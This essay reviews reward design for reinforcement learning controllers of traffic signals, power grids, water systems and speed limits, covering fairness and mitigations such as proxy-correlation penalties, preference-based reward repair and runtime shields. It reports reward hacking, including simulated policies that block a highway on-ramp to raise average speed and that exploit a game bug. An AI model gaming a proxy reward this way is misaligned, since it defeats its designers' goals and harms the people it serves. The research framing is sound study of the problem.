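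Cabrejas Egea, Howell and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning Traffic Signal Control*, compared a dozen rewards in a simulation of a real four-arm junction in Greater Manchester. They calibrated the simulation with three and a half months of data from cameras made by Vivacity Labs, where three of the four researchers worked. After the minimum green time, the policy chose every 0.6 seconds whether to extend the current green or switch between the main road and the side roads. The researchers trained ten policies per reward, kept the best, and tested it 100 times at each of three traffic levels. They measured success by the average time a vehicle spent stopped.

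Rewarding average speed, adjusted for demand, gave the shortest waits at every traffic level. At the highest level, 2,400 vehicles an hour, the average wait was 14.3 seconds, compared with 27.9 under a conventional vehicle-actuated controller. Rewarding throughput gave the worst result, 55.7 seconds, probably because nearly every car gets through eventually when traffic is below saturation, so the total count barely differs between policies and provides little signal for training.

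At the highest traffic level, a policy rewarded for reducing stopped time did worse than one rewarded for speed, with an average of 26.3 seconds, even though stopped time was what the researchers measured. Cabrejas Egea and colleagues suggest that the stopped-time reward ignores cars creeping forward in a jam because they count as moving, while the speed reward takes them into account. They also point out that a waiting time depends on earlier moments, whereas this kind of learning works best with a snapshot of the present.

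The real junction has a stage that serves only pedestrians. The researchers left it out of the simulation to make their results comparable with earlier work. As a result, the winning policy never had to stop traffic for pedestrians.

In *Challenges in Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning-based Traffic Signal Control*, Schumacher, Adriano and Giese (2023) wanted a traffic signal that minimizes CO2 emissions, so they first tried rewarding low emissions directly. At a simulated crossing of two roads, the policy improved only during its first simulated hour of training. A policy rewarded for average speed ended up with lower emissions. The CO2 reward failed because it was hard to learn from, not because it had a loophole. Much of what determines a car's emissions is outside the signal's control, so the reward was a poor measure of whether the last change of lights was a good one.

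A reward based on braking was worse. Across training, runs with better braking scores tended to have higher emissions (a rank correlation of 0.51, where a useful reward would have a strongly negative one). A possible reason is that a car standing at a red light does no braking while its engine runs.

Schumacher and colleagues got the lowest emissions in both traffic patterns they tried when they weighted braking and queue length equally. The benefit disappeared when nearly all the weight was on one of the two. Combining queue length with speed worked only if the weight on queue length was close to zero. They acknowledge that they could not tell in advance which combinations would work. An agency that adjusts its weights after a public consultation therefore can't assume that the controller's behavior will shift smoothly toward what the public asked for, and has to retrain the controller and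 check the result.

### From one junction to a town

In *Reward Function Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, Koohy, Stein and colleagues tested eleven rewards on a simulated road network based on Ingolstadt, Germany, with traffic calibrated to the real town. All the junctions learned at the same time, each with its own policy. The baseline was the researchers' own implementation of MOVA, a British system for isolated junctions that extends green lights by fixed rules. They ran each reward 20 times with normal traffic and again with about 50% more.

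| Reward | Manchester junction, 2,117 vehicles/h | Ingolstadt, normal traffic | Ingolstadt, 1.5 times the traffic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average speed | 8.6 s | 1,282 s | 1,380 s |
| Queue length | 9.0 s | 67 s | 320 s |
| Total waiting time | 11.9 s | 34 s | 186 s |
| Longest wait × queue length | not tested | 41 s | 118 s |
| Conventional controller | 14.8 s | 163 s | 220 s |

The figures are average waits per vehicle. Those for Ingolstadt cover a whole trip, so the waits in the two places can't be compared directly, but the rankings of the rewards can. The average-speed reward ranked near the top in one place and last in the other, where the average wait was more than 21 minutes. Koohy and colleagues suspect that the policies could not learn what was causing their low scores, because the signal upstream largely controls how traffic arrives and its policy keeps changing as it learns.

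The formula may have made this worse. It divides by the number of approaching cars, so one stopped car and one moving car get the same score as fifty stopped and fifty moving. As a queue grows, each additional car lowers the score by less than the one before. This did no visible harm in Manchester, where the queues were short and there was no neighboring junction to send more cars.

Rewarding the controller for short queues worked better than MOVA in normal traffic but worse in heavy traffic. Koohy and colleagues explain that if only queues count, the signal nearly always favors the direction with the most traffic, and a few cars crossing it wait a long time. This matches the side-street arithmetic in the previous section. Their best reward for heavy traffic multiplies the queue by the longest wait of any car, so one car left waiting worsens the whole score. Its results still varied more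 between runs than MOVA's did, with a standard error of 22 seconds against 4, and an agency might reasonably prefer longer waits if they are more predictable.

Long waits can also disappear from the results. SUMO, the open-source simulator used in all the traffic studies so far, leaves out of its trip records any car that has not arrived when the simulation ends. A policy that strands drivers can therefore appear to do better than one that gets everybody through slowly. Koohy and colleagues limited the extra traffic to 50% for this reason. If some drivers were still stuck at the end of the average-speed runs, the 21-minute figure is probably too low.

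Later work applies the longest-wait idea inconsistently. *DeCoR* (2026) extends it to pedestrians, with separate terms for people on foot and in vehicles and a penalty that grows exponentially with extreme delays. *A Distributionally Robust Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Intelligent Intersection Control* (2026) includes waiting time in the reward for an artificial 5-by-5 grid of streets, to keep a few vehicles from waiting indefinitely. For a second network, modeled on Monaco, the researchers dropped that term and kept only queue length, because on roads of such different lengths and capacities, waiting times made the reward too erratic for the junctions to learn to coordinate. That was a sensible engineering decision, but it left the more realistic network without the protection against indefinite waits.

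Another recent formula includes waiting but stops counting it at a certain point. In *Adaptive traffic signal control optimization using a novel road partition* (2026), the reward is

$$r = -0.7\,\min\!\left(\tfrac{w}{200}, 1\right) + 0.2\,\min\!\left(\tfrac{v}{20}, 1\right) - 0.1\,\min\!\left(\tfrac{f}{100}, 1\right),$$

where $w$ is average waiting time in seconds, $v$ is average speed in meters per second and $f$ is fuel consumption in milliliters. Below the caps, one extra meter per second of speed makes up for about 3 extra seconds of waiting. Once the average wait reaches 200 seconds, more waiting costs nothing at all, although a little extra speed still earns reward. The researchers chose 200 as a typical maximum, and in ordinary traffic the cap may never matter. It would matter in a bad jam, when drivers most need the signal to respond to their waiting.

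### What a power grid's score counts

In RTE's Learning to Run a Power Network contests, each entry controls a grid in a simulator called Grid2Op, often for a week, while demand changes and lines fail. The first contest scored the spare capacity on the lines and gave zero to any run with a cascading failure, according to *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019). Later contests based the score on monetary costs. *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (Serré, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2022) lists those for the 2022 contest: the electricity lost as heat in the lines, the price of the controller's own actions and, if there is a blackout, all the electricity still to be supplied in that run, multiplied by the market price.

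The organizers convert the cost into a score. An immediate blackout gets −100, doing nothing gets 0, and finishing every run gets 80. The last 20 points are for keeping the cost low.

The score does not record which customers lose supply. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) explains that a run ends as soon as any substation fails to meet some of its demand. If a substation with 1% of the demand loses power on Wednesday at noon, the penalty covers the whole grid's demand from then until the end of the week. The penalty would be the same if every substation lost power at that moment. *Beyond Scripted Search* (2026), which uses Grid2Op to test automated reward design, describes the worst case on the scale in the same terms, as the average price times total demand, summed over the entire run.

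Under this rule, a policy can't improve its score by sacrificing a village to save a city, because losing the village is penalized as heavily as losing everything. Once some loss is unavoidable, though, the score is the same whether the blackout is small or large, and whether or not it hits a district with a hospital. The score is higher only if the blackout comes later. Real operators sometimes disconnect some customers deliberately to keep the rest of the grid running, and someone must decide which ones. Contest entries can switch lines, rearrange substations, change generation or use batteries, but they can't choose which customers to disconnect.

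Entrants may train on any reward, so there can be a second gap, between the training reward and the contest score. *Think Twice, Act Once* (2025) uses a training reward that measures efficiency as total load divided by total production. This ratio falls when more electricity turns into heat in the lines, and it contains no more information about location than the contest score does.

Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025), in *RL2Grid*, turned the contest simulator into a standard test with runs of a month. At each step the reward is

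$$R = \alpha R_{\text{survive}} + \beta R_{\text{overload}} + \eta R_{\text{cost}},$$

that is, a constant for keeping the grid running, a term for spare capacity on the lines, and a term for the cost of changing generation and of energy losses. Some versions of the test add a limit on unmet demand. The controller violates it if total generation is below total demand or if part of the grid becomes disconnected. Unmet demand is a yes-or-no flag for the whole grid, with no size and no address.

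On the smallest grid, with 14 substations, the strongest of the standard learning algorithms kept the power on for 74% of the month. It reached 99% when a fixed rule kept it from acting unless a line was above 95% of its capacity. On the larger grids in the comparison, with 36 and 118 substations, no algorithm got past 29%. Each algorithm trained for at most 48 hours, so longer training might improve the results. The rule comes from operators' practice, and it improved the results of all three algorithms on every one of these grids.

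Marchesini and colleagues trained policies with limits using the price method from the previous section, which raises the penalty for breaking a limit until the policy respects it. These policies kept the grid running for less time and overloaded the lines more severely than policies trained without limits. The researchers think the limits made the task too hard to learn. The theorem that limits and weights are equivalent also doesn't cover unmet demand, where the limit is zero violations. It requires some policy that stays strictly inside every limit, and no policy can have fewer than zero violations. This evidence suggests that limits can make a policy much harder to train than weights do, though the public may find limits easier to discuss.

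Real grids often divide control among several centers. Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues (2026) test that arrangement in *MARL2Grid-TR*, using separate learned controllers that each observe part of the grid. They report that current methods struggle with it.

A test with ISO New England, which runs the grid in six northeastern US states, went better. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems*, trained a policy to correct voltages on the operator's model, simplified from about 21,000 connection points to about 1,200. They trained it on 20 combinations of line failures, then tested it on 10 new ones. In 5,000 trials, all on the computer model rather than the live grid, it brought the voltages back into range in a single step every time.

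The example reward is positive if every voltage is within 5% of its normal value and negative if any is outside that range, with a larger penalty for a very large deviation. Like the blackout rule, this prevents the policy from neglecting one place to benefit another, as long as it can bring every voltage within range. If it can't, one bad voltage gets the same score as a hundred moderately bad ones.

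In a related test on an artificial 200-point grid for Illinois, the reward counted voltages but not how much equipment the policy used to correct them. The grid had 17 transformers with tap changers, which step the voltage up or down, and the policy moved all 17 in 2,605 of 10,000 cases. Shi and colleagues describe those cases as requiring all the movements. But when they added a reward for each device left alone, the number of movements fell and the voltages remained under control, so at least some of the movement was unnecessary. A score based only on voltage would not have shown the problem, and recognizing it took people who knew that operators want to spare their equipment.

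### Pumps, tanks and storm basins

In water systems, the published simulations show more about how researchers write rewards than about how policies exploit them. *The Pump Scheduling Problem* (Donâncio, Vercouter and Roclawski, 2022) presents a simulator of a real water utility with four pumps and two elevated tanks, along with three years of minute-by-minute records of how people ran it. The operators fill the tanks before the daily peak in demand and then let the level fall so the water does not sit too long. They keep at least 3 meters of water in reserve and generally switch each pump on no more than once a day.

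Donâncio and colleagues put these habits into a reward. If the water is slightly below the 3-meter mark, the penalty each minute is 10 times the shortfall in meters. In one version of the reward, the electricity term is $-e^{-1/P}$, where $P$ is the power of the running pump, so the electricity penalty is always below 1 per minute. A shortfall of 10 centimeters therefore outweighs any possible saving of electricity in that minute. That seems reasonable for a utility that worries about fires and burst pipes, but it depends on the value someone chose for a constant in the code.

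If $P$ is in kilowatts, the electricity term is nearly the same for pumps of very different power. The penalty is 0.990 per minute for a 100-kilowatt pump and 0.995 for a 200-kilowatt pump. Running the smaller pump for 60 minutes uses 100 kilowatt-hours and incurs a penalty of 59.4, while running the larger one for 40 minutes uses 133 kilowatt-hours and incurs a penalty of only 39.8. A policy trained on this term alone would learn to reduce pumping time and could waste electricity as a result. Other terms in the reward might offset this, and Donâncio and colleagues do not claim that their formulas lead to the best policies. They say the reward is difficult to specify because it has to balance goals that may conflict.

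To account for water quality, the reward includes a bonus of 10 the first time each day that the tank level drops below 6 meters. This copies the operators' practice of letting the level drop to keep the water fresh. The controller would get the same bonus if the water were contaminated, because the reward doesn't include any measurement of water quality.

In stormwater control, the penalty weights can determine who gets flooded. The storm basin controller for Ann Arbor, which performed worse than a simple rule that fills the basins equally, had to balance water held in the basins against flow released downstream. Suppose a storm brings 1,000 cubic meters more water than a basin can hold and the stream below can safely carry together. The controller can let the excess overflow beside the basin or release it downstream. If the penalty per cubic meter is 1 beside the basin and 1.1 downstream,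 the policy with the lowest total penalty floods the land beside the basin with all 1,000 cubic meters. Lowering the downstream weight to 0.9 moves the whole flood downstream.

Squaring the volumes before weighting them makes the result less abrupt. With the same weights, the amount beside the basin goes from 524 cubic meters to 474. An engineer might choose whichever formula trains better without noticing that the squared one divides the flood between the two places, while the other puts it all in one. Neither formula includes the number of homes in either place.

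### Chosen errors and drivers who never complain

The experiments by Pan and colleagues show that an ordinary-looking reward can fail, and that a larger policy can exploit a reward on which a small one behaves well. Five of the nine proxies failed, but that is not an estimate of how often real rewards go wrong, because Pan and colleagues chose the proxies to study failure. A transport agency's engineers might also avoid all nine and still make a mistake that nobody has simulated.

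The "true" reward is also the researchers' choice. In their insulin test, Pan and colleagues used the patient's medical risk as the proxy and the cost of treatment as the true goal, imagining a patient who could not afford the safest plan. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* describes an insulin test with cost as the proxy and medical risk as the true goal. A policy that counts as reward hacking in one study could therefore count as a success in the other. Even in traffic, where commute time seems an easy choice over speed, someone had to decide that the average trip mattered rather than the longest.

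Some failures come from flaws in the simulator. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flawed scores from flawed simulated worlds, though it notes that the boundary is fuzzy. Pan and colleagues encountered a flawed simulated world in Riverraid, where some policies used a bug to stop the plane at the start of the level and collected reward for staying alive. Real streets don't have that bug, but their broken detectors, roadworks and delivery vans could each create a loophole that a clean simulation lacks.

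Simulated people also don't react when a controller treats them badly. The human drivers in the on-ramp test follow a formula: they go as fast as they can without getting too close to the car ahead. They don't sound their horns, turn around, drive through a red light or call the city. On a real ramp, people would probably call within the hour about a car that never merged, so the most spectacular failure in this literature may be one of the easiest to catch. People might not call about a side-street wait that grows from one minute to three, and none of these simulations can show how long that wait would last as a problem.

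## Simulations of proposed corrections

Researchers have tried to correct bad objectives when writing the reward, while training the policy, and just before each action takes effect. Nearly all the tests are simulations, which can show whether a correction works against a known fault. They can show whether it would help the people a controller serves worst only if the designers compared outcomes for those people.

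### Fairness inside the objective

A fairness formula compares parties, so someone has to decide who they are. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an early example, compared the eight lanes of one simulated junction. Its controller minimized a generalized Gini function of the lanes' expected waits (the weighted sum described earlier, in which the worst outcome gets the largest weight).

Siddique, Li and Cao (2025), in *Fairness in Traffic Control*, applied the same function across intersections. Each signal in their networks has its own learned controller, and they found that standard training often treats some intersections worse than others. In *Towards Fair and Efficient Policy Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the same three researchers show how the function enters training. If $J^a$ is the long-run reward of controller $a$, the policies' parameters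 $\theta$ move in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta\, \phi_w(J) = \sum_a w_{\text{rank}(a)}\, \nabla_\theta J^a,$$

where the controller with the lowest reward has rank 1 and the largest weight. With three controllers and weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a change that gains the worst-off controller one unit is worth making unless it costs the best-off one more than six. The tests of this formula used two small games. For signals, Siddique and colleagues adapted three standard algorithms and report that the fair versions beat existing methods on both efficiency and equity in six simulated traffic environments.

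Equalizing delay across intersections can still leave large differences between drivers at the same intersection. Suppose there are two copies of the junction from the theory section, each with 1,200 main-road cars and 6 side-street cars an hour, and a green for the side street every 346 seconds. The average delay is 1.7 seconds per car at both, so there is no inequality for a Gini function across intersections to correct, even though side-street drivers wait an average of 173 seconds.

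Simulations in which fairness appears to add no delay also deserve suspicion. No fairness term can push total delay below its minimum, so if a fair controller has less total delay than an "efficient" one, the efficient one had not reached the minimum. The comparison may still be useful to an agency, which has to choose among existing controllers, but it doesn't show how much delay fairness would add relative to a well-trained efficient controller.

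Liu and Gayah's version of max pressure, which involves no learning, counts all the delay that waiting cars have built up. They measured fairness between individual vehicles by the standard deviation of delay, first at a single simulated junction. With 1,000 more vehicles an hour on the north-south approaches than on the east-west ones, their older delay-based rule made drivers turning left from the quieter road wait 59 seconds longer than drivers going straight or right from the busy one. That gap is more than three times the junction's average delay. Counting accumulated delay cut the standard deviation by 13% in balanced traffic and 35% in the most unbalanced case, while raising average delay by less than 2 seconds per vehicle. On a 4-by-4 grid of streets, average delay was close to that of the best alternative and sometimes lower. However, the new rule lacks max pressure's stability guarantee.

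The rule also requires data on how long each car has waited. Liu and Gayah simulated a city in which only some cars report their positions and the controller ignores the rest. When 60% or fewer reported, their rule had the lowest average delay of the four they compared. But a street full of older cars that don't report would presumably get less green time than an equally busy street of new ones, and the controller's fairness measure would not reflect the difference.

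### Adding fairness to SCOOT and SCATS

FairSCOSCA, which doesn't learn either, starts from SCOOT and SCATS, systems that cities already run. Their exact code is secret, so Riehl and colleagues built one approximation of both and tested two additions to it separately. When the software is about to lengthen the green for the fullest phase, the first addition subtracts a penalty that grows exponentially with the accumulated waiting time on the streets facing red. When a car arrives at a red light that still has a long time to run, the second ends the current green a few seconds early and returns those seconds in the next cycle.

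They simulated five signals along a main road in Esslingen, Germany, with traffic from a weekday afternoon peak, and ran each controller 20 times.

| Controller | Average delay | Longest delay | Gini index of delay | Median delay, main road | Median delay, side roads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SCOOT/SCATS approximation | 127 s | 878 s | 0.509 | 115 s | 138 s |
| With accumulated waits | 114 s | 852 s | 0.499 | 98 s | 129 s |
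| With early switching | 129 s | 808 s | 0.496 | 115 s | 140 s |
| Max pressure | 145 s | 1,247 s | 0.577 | 133 s | 164 s |
| Fixed cycle | 325 s | 2,677 s | 0.641 | 318 s | 338 s |

The longest delay varied by hundreds of seconds between runs, so I would not read much into a drop of 26 or 70 seconds.

Counting accumulated waits cut the median delay by 17 seconds on the main road and 9 seconds on the side roads, so the gap between them grew from 22 seconds to 31.

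In a separate breakdown in the same work, however, the same addition raises average delay from 135 to 143 seconds for drivers who start on the main road and from 141 to 144 for those who start on side roads, which nearly closes the gap between the groups. If every trip starts on one or the other, the two sets of figures can't cover the same trips, because an overall average of 114 seconds can't be lower than the averages of both groups. The fairness addition might have reduced average delay by 13 seconds or increased it by between 3 and 8. Riehl and colleagues also tuned the controllers to minimize average delay, so the experiment doesn't show how much equality the additions could achieve if tuned for it.

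### Fairness as a limit, and who counts as a party

A designer can also leave the reward unchanged and set fairness as a limit. Haydari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) do this in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Fair and Environmentally Efficient Traffic Signal Controllers*, where their controller, FAirLight, has limits on both air pollution and unfairness in how it schedules traffic. The method handles limits on peaks as well as averages. They report good average waiting times for both a single signal and a network.

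*A Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Traffic Signal Control* (2025) limits green times and the skipping of greens or phases, which protects roads into an intersection that a controller might otherwise neglect. On three real-world datasets, the method did 10% to 13% better than three standard algorithms. Evidently, limits don't always make training as hard as they did on the simulated power grids in the previous section.

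*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Fair Traffic Signal Control* (Raeis and Leon-Garcia, 2021) compares streams of traffic and aims to give each one service in proportion to a preset weight. Because a signal must hold each phase for a minimum time, the controller can keep deviations from those proportions small but not eliminate them. Someone still has to set the weights, and basing them on traffic volume would favor the busy road again.

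In most of this work, a party is a vehicle or a group of vehicles. Zhang, Nassir and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity*, reviewed 44 recent papers on learned control of several signals and found only 2 whose rewards also covered other ways of traveling, such as walking. Their own controller, for a corridor in Melbourne, penalizes the number of people delayed, including pedestrians and passengers, and reduced that number in simulations of seven traffic scenarios. Giving each person equal weight does not ensure that people have similar waits. Like a queue-length reward, this penalty comes close to minimizing total waiting time, so a lone pedestrian still counts for far less than a full tram.

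None of these measures compares neighborhoods or uses data on the people who live in them. Riehl and colleagues say their model leaves out socio-demographics, means of transport and trip purpose, which may affect people's sense of fairness. Making neighborhoods the parties in a generalized Gini function would only partly help, because the function gives the same score if two parties swap outcomes. It would protect whichever neighborhood has the worst service now, but give no extra weight to one that has had bad service for decades. In *Beyond Scalar Welfare*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) propose "identity-aware" equity for groups of learned controllers, which would still require an agency to supply the identities. They mention traffic signals as one setting where controllers share resources.

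### Staying close to trusted behavior

Another approach accepts that the reward is faulty and limits how far training can exploit it. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) start from the idea that designers choose a proxy by imagining ordinary behavior and picking something that tracks their goal under it. They count a proxy as acceptable if it has a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward across the situations and actions that a chosen reference policy produces. They define reward hacking as the case where a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

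The blocked on-ramp fits this definition. Among simulated human drivers, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. The correlation breaks down once a policy parks cars on the ramp, which human drivers hardly ever do. (Pan and colleagues measured a negative correlation in their version of this test, presumably because they sampled different behavior.)

Laidlaw and colleagues therefore charge the policy for spending time in situations that are rare under the reference. Training maximizes

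$$J(\pi, \tilde R) - \lambda \sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{ref}})}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2},$$

where $\tilde R$ is the proxy, $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ is its standard deviation under the reference policy, and $\mu$ is the share of time a policy spends in each situation and action, with later moments discounted. The term $\chi^2$ is the average of $\mu_\pi/\mu_{\text{ref}} - 1$ over what the new policy does. They prove that if the proxy rises by more than the penalty, the true reward is also higher than under the reference.

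Suppose that human drivers stand still on a clear ramp 0.1% of the time and that $r$ is 0.8. A policy that parks there half the time has a $\chi^2$ of about 249 and a penalty of 9.5 standard deviations of the proxy, so parking is worthwhile only if it raises average speed by more than that. For a policy that stands still 0.2% of the time, twice as often as people do, the penalty is only 0.02 standard deviations.

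In the traffic simulation, where the true reward is minus the total commute time, the results in thousands were as follows:

| Policy | True reward |
| --- | --- |
| Trained on average speed alone | −57.38 |
| Reference (model of human driving) | −2.28 |
| Trained on average speed with the penalty | −1.15 |
| Trained on commute time itself | −0.93 |

The penalty prevented the disaster and still achieved about 84% of the possible improvement over human driving. These results are medians of five runs at the best penalty strength tested. But finding that strength and calculating $r$ both require the true reward, which the method assumes nobody has.

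A simpler penalty compares only the actions the two policies take in the same situation. It worked almost as well for traffic (−1.29) but failed in a simulation of insulin dosing, where a policy can give slightly less insulin than the reference each time until the patient's blood sugar is far outside the healthy range. A pump that runs slightly too little every hour could similarly let a tank run empty, so comparing situations is probably safer for water systems.

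*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) trains policies against the worst true reward consistent with its correlation with the proxy. In five test environments, these policies did better in the worst case than those of Laidlaw and colleagues. One version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, so engineers can see which features would do the most damage if the proxy were wrong about them, though not features that nobody listed. The correlation also doesn't constrain the true reward in situations the reference policy never visits, so the worst-case reward there can be arbitrarily bad.

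### When the reference is itself unfair

A model of human driving is an uncontroversial reference for the on-ramp, because nearly everyone merges. The obvious reference for a traffic signal is the timing plan already in place, and for pumps it is the operators' records, such as the three years of data that Donâncio and colleagues published. An agency can get either without asking users, but both describe current practice, which may already neglect some people.

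The definition of reward hacking doesn't cover that neglect. If the old plan keeps drivers on a side street waiting for three minutes and the new policy does the same while moving main-road traffic faster, the total improves and the new policy doesn't count as hacking.

The penalty can also discourage a correction. Suppose an old plan opens a pedestrian crossing 1% of the time, and the agency adds pedestrians to the reward to change this. With $r$ at 0.8 again, a policy that opens the crossing 10% of the time incurs a penalty of about half a standard deviation. The formula penalizes any departure from the old plan, whether it is a blocked ramp or a crossing that opens more often. Training against the worst case is even stricter when a policy adds a service the old plan never provided. An agency could weaken the penalty or take its reference from a part of the city with good service, but it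 would first have to find out which parts have good service.

### Repairing the reward with preferences

The method in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, from October 2025, uses a reference policy for contrast instead of as a model to stay close to. It keeps the designer's proxy and learns a correction $g$ to add to it:

$$\hat r_{t+1} = \hat r_{\text{proxy}} + g_t.$$

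In each round, the program trains a policy on the current reward and pairs its runs with runs of the reference policy. A judge picks the better run in each pair, and a neural network adjusts $g$ to match the judge's choices. The method is meant to leave the reward alone when the original proxy already ranked a pair correctly. If the proxy was wrong, the method favors lowering the rejected run's reward over raising the other run's, because most known cases of reward hacking come from proxies that score some bad behavior too highly.

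On the highway, one run in a pair shows cars parked on the ramp and the other shows cars merging as human drivers would. A judge who cares about commute time picks the merging run. The correction then lowers the reward when the ramp is blocked, so the next policy gains less by blocking it. The repaired rewards produced policies that beat the reference in all four test environments. The method was weakest in traffic, the only environment where it never led every alternative by a statistically significant margin, though no alternative beat it after the first round.

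The method also matched or beat the alternatives when the reference was a randomly initialized policy. An unfair timing plan is therefore less of a problem as a reference, since the judge can prefer the new policy's behavior, but the outcome then depends more on the judge.

In these experiments the judge was a program that compared runs by their true reward, with some randomness in its choices. The researchers explain that collecting so many preferences from experts would have cost too much. Because the program compared runs only by the true reward, it could not account for anything that reward left out. In the previous section's invented example, blocking the ramp shortens the average commute when the highway is busy enough. A judge that looks only at the average would then tend to pick that run, and the repair would leave the driver on the ramp.

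A public agency would have to choose human judges. The method is designed for a "stakeholder" who wrote the proxy and knows its purpose, who in a city would probably be a traffic engineer. Engineers may know the junction well, but they would be judging on behalf of people they have not asked. Asking everyone who uses the junction raises a different problem, because the method fits one reward to all the answers. If drivers at the junction with the quiet side street each preferred the run that was faster for them, the vote would be 1,200 to 6 against the side street. Judges also compare whole runs, so they might miss one long wait among hundreds of short ones unless someone pointed it out.

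### Checking each action before it takes effect

A runtime shield is a safety guard that tests each proposed action, often in a fast simulation, before it reaches the equipment. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, built one for Grid2Op, the simulator used in the power network contests. The learned policy proposes an action $a$ in situation $s$, and the shield simulates the next step and accepts the action only if

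$$\max_{\ell}\ \rho_\ell\big(f(s,a)\big) \le 1,$$

where $f$ predicts the next state of the grid and $\rho_\ell$ is the load on line $\ell$ divided by its limit. If any line would go over its limit, the shield searches a short list of precautionary actions, such as disconnecting a line or changing generation, and picks a safe one that differs from the proposal in the fewest controls.

On a grid with 14 substations and runs of up to 200 steps, the learned policy lasted an average of 164.3 steps alone and 187.6 with a shield. With the shield, the average peak load fell from 92% of the limit to 89%. When Malik forced a line out of service, the unshielded policy usually failed within 50 steps. A two-level version, in which a high-level policy sets goals for the grid's layout and the shield checks the resulting actions, lasted the full run and needed few interventions.

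Random actions with a shield lasted only 102.1 steps, so the results don't fully support Malik's claim that the shield's guarantee holds however bad the policy is. A likely reason is that the shield checks only one step ahead, so an action can pass the test and still lead to a state where every available action fails it. The prediction $f(s,a)$ also leaves out disturbances, so the simulation can miss an overload caused by a line failing during the next step. This kind of shield makes failures rarer but still needs a competent policy.

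Shields work best against hazards that engineers can list in advance and recognize from a single predicted state, such as overloaded power lines or conflicting green lights. Similarly, *SafeLight* (2023) enforces road safety standards on learned traffic signals, with the aim of zero collisions.

The policy can choose whichever action earns the most reward among those that pass. Suppose one grid layout runs the only two lines into a district at 99% of their limits every evening, while another keeps every line in the grid at 90% for slightly more money. Both layouts pass Malik's test. A policy that minimizes cost picks the cheaper one, and the district with the nearly full lines is the most likely to lose power when something breaks. The shield has the same problem when it ranks its own corrections by how many controls they change. Two corrections that change one control each are tied, even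 if one leaves a hospital with a single supply line.

On the roads, a shield that enforces only yellow times and minimum greens would allow a twenty-minute red on a side street. A cap on each red would prevent this, because the shield can check at any moment how long the current red has lasted. Unequal service over months is harder to catch this way. With a 120-second cap, a neighborhood where every red lasts 115 seconds and one where every red lasts 30 seconds would both pass every check.

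A shield could in principle keep a running total of waiting time for each neighborhood and force a change when the totals drift too far apart. Someone would have to draw the neighborhoods' boundaries and choose the largest acceptable gap. Engineers can calculate a power line's limit from the temperature at which it overheats, but no similar measurement determines how much of the waiting a neighborhood should bear. Malik suggests using the number of blocked actions as a sign of how well a policy fits its limits, but that number could fall to zero while drivers on the same side street kept waiting longer than drivers elsewhere.

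## Learned controllers in real service

On March 8, 2024, a learned policy began setting the speed limits on 17 miles of Interstate 24 between Nashville and Murfreesboro, Tennessee. It replaced rules written by engineers, which had set the limits since June 2023. The road carries more than 160,000 vehicles on an average day, and the limits appear on electronic signs on 67 overhead gantries about half a mile apart. When traffic slows, the signs upstream lower the limit in steps so that drivers are already braking when they reach the back of the queue.

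*Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes its system as the first field deployment in which many learned controllers set speed limits together. Most of the team works at Vanderbilt University, which developed the policy, and the team also produced much of the evidence about it. Other researchers had already tested RL on the same highway in November 2022, when they put RL controllers in 100 vehicles to smooth out stop-and-go traffic, according to the group's conference paper, *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The speed limits, by contrast, are in daily use and apply to every driver on the road.

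### What the policy sees and what earns reward

Every 30 seconds, the controller for each gantry receives the speed and occupancy measured by a nearby radar sensor, the same readings from the next sensor upstream, and the limit just chosen for the next gantry downstream. Occupancy is the share of time a vehicle is in front of the sensor. The controller then picks a speed limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph. The controllers choose in order, starting at the downstream end of the road, and all use the same neural network.

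Zhang, Quinones-Grueiro and colleagues (2023), in *MARVEL*, the design paper, give the reward as a weighted sum of terms for adaptability, safety and mobility:

$$r = 0.2\,r_{\text{adapt}} + 0.3\,r_{\text{safe}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{mob}}.$$

The adaptability term is −10 if traffic is moving at 35 mph or less and the sign shows anything but 30, and 0 otherwise. The safety term gives a bonus for bringing the limit down in steps of 10 mph and a penalty for a larger step, which is 4 points for a step of 20 mph. The mobility term depends on the measured speed $v$, capped at 70 mph:

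$$r_{\text{mob}} = \frac{e^{v/70} - 1}{e - 1},$$

so it rises from 0 in standing traffic to 1 at 70 mph.

Mobility has the largest of the three weights, but the other two terms can change the reward more. Failing to show 30 mph in a jam loses 0.2 × 10 = 2 points, and a 20 mph step between neighboring signs loses 1.2, while mobility can earn at most 0.5. Someone who reviewed only the weights would wrongly conclude that mobility was the main goal.

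The reward does not include crashes or local streets. It uses orderly steps as a proxy for safety, which makes sense because crashes are too rare to give a controller useful feedback every 30 seconds. The mobility term rewards average speed, the same kind of proxy that led simulated cars to block a highway ramp. This policy has less room to exploit that proxy because it can only change the number on a sign.

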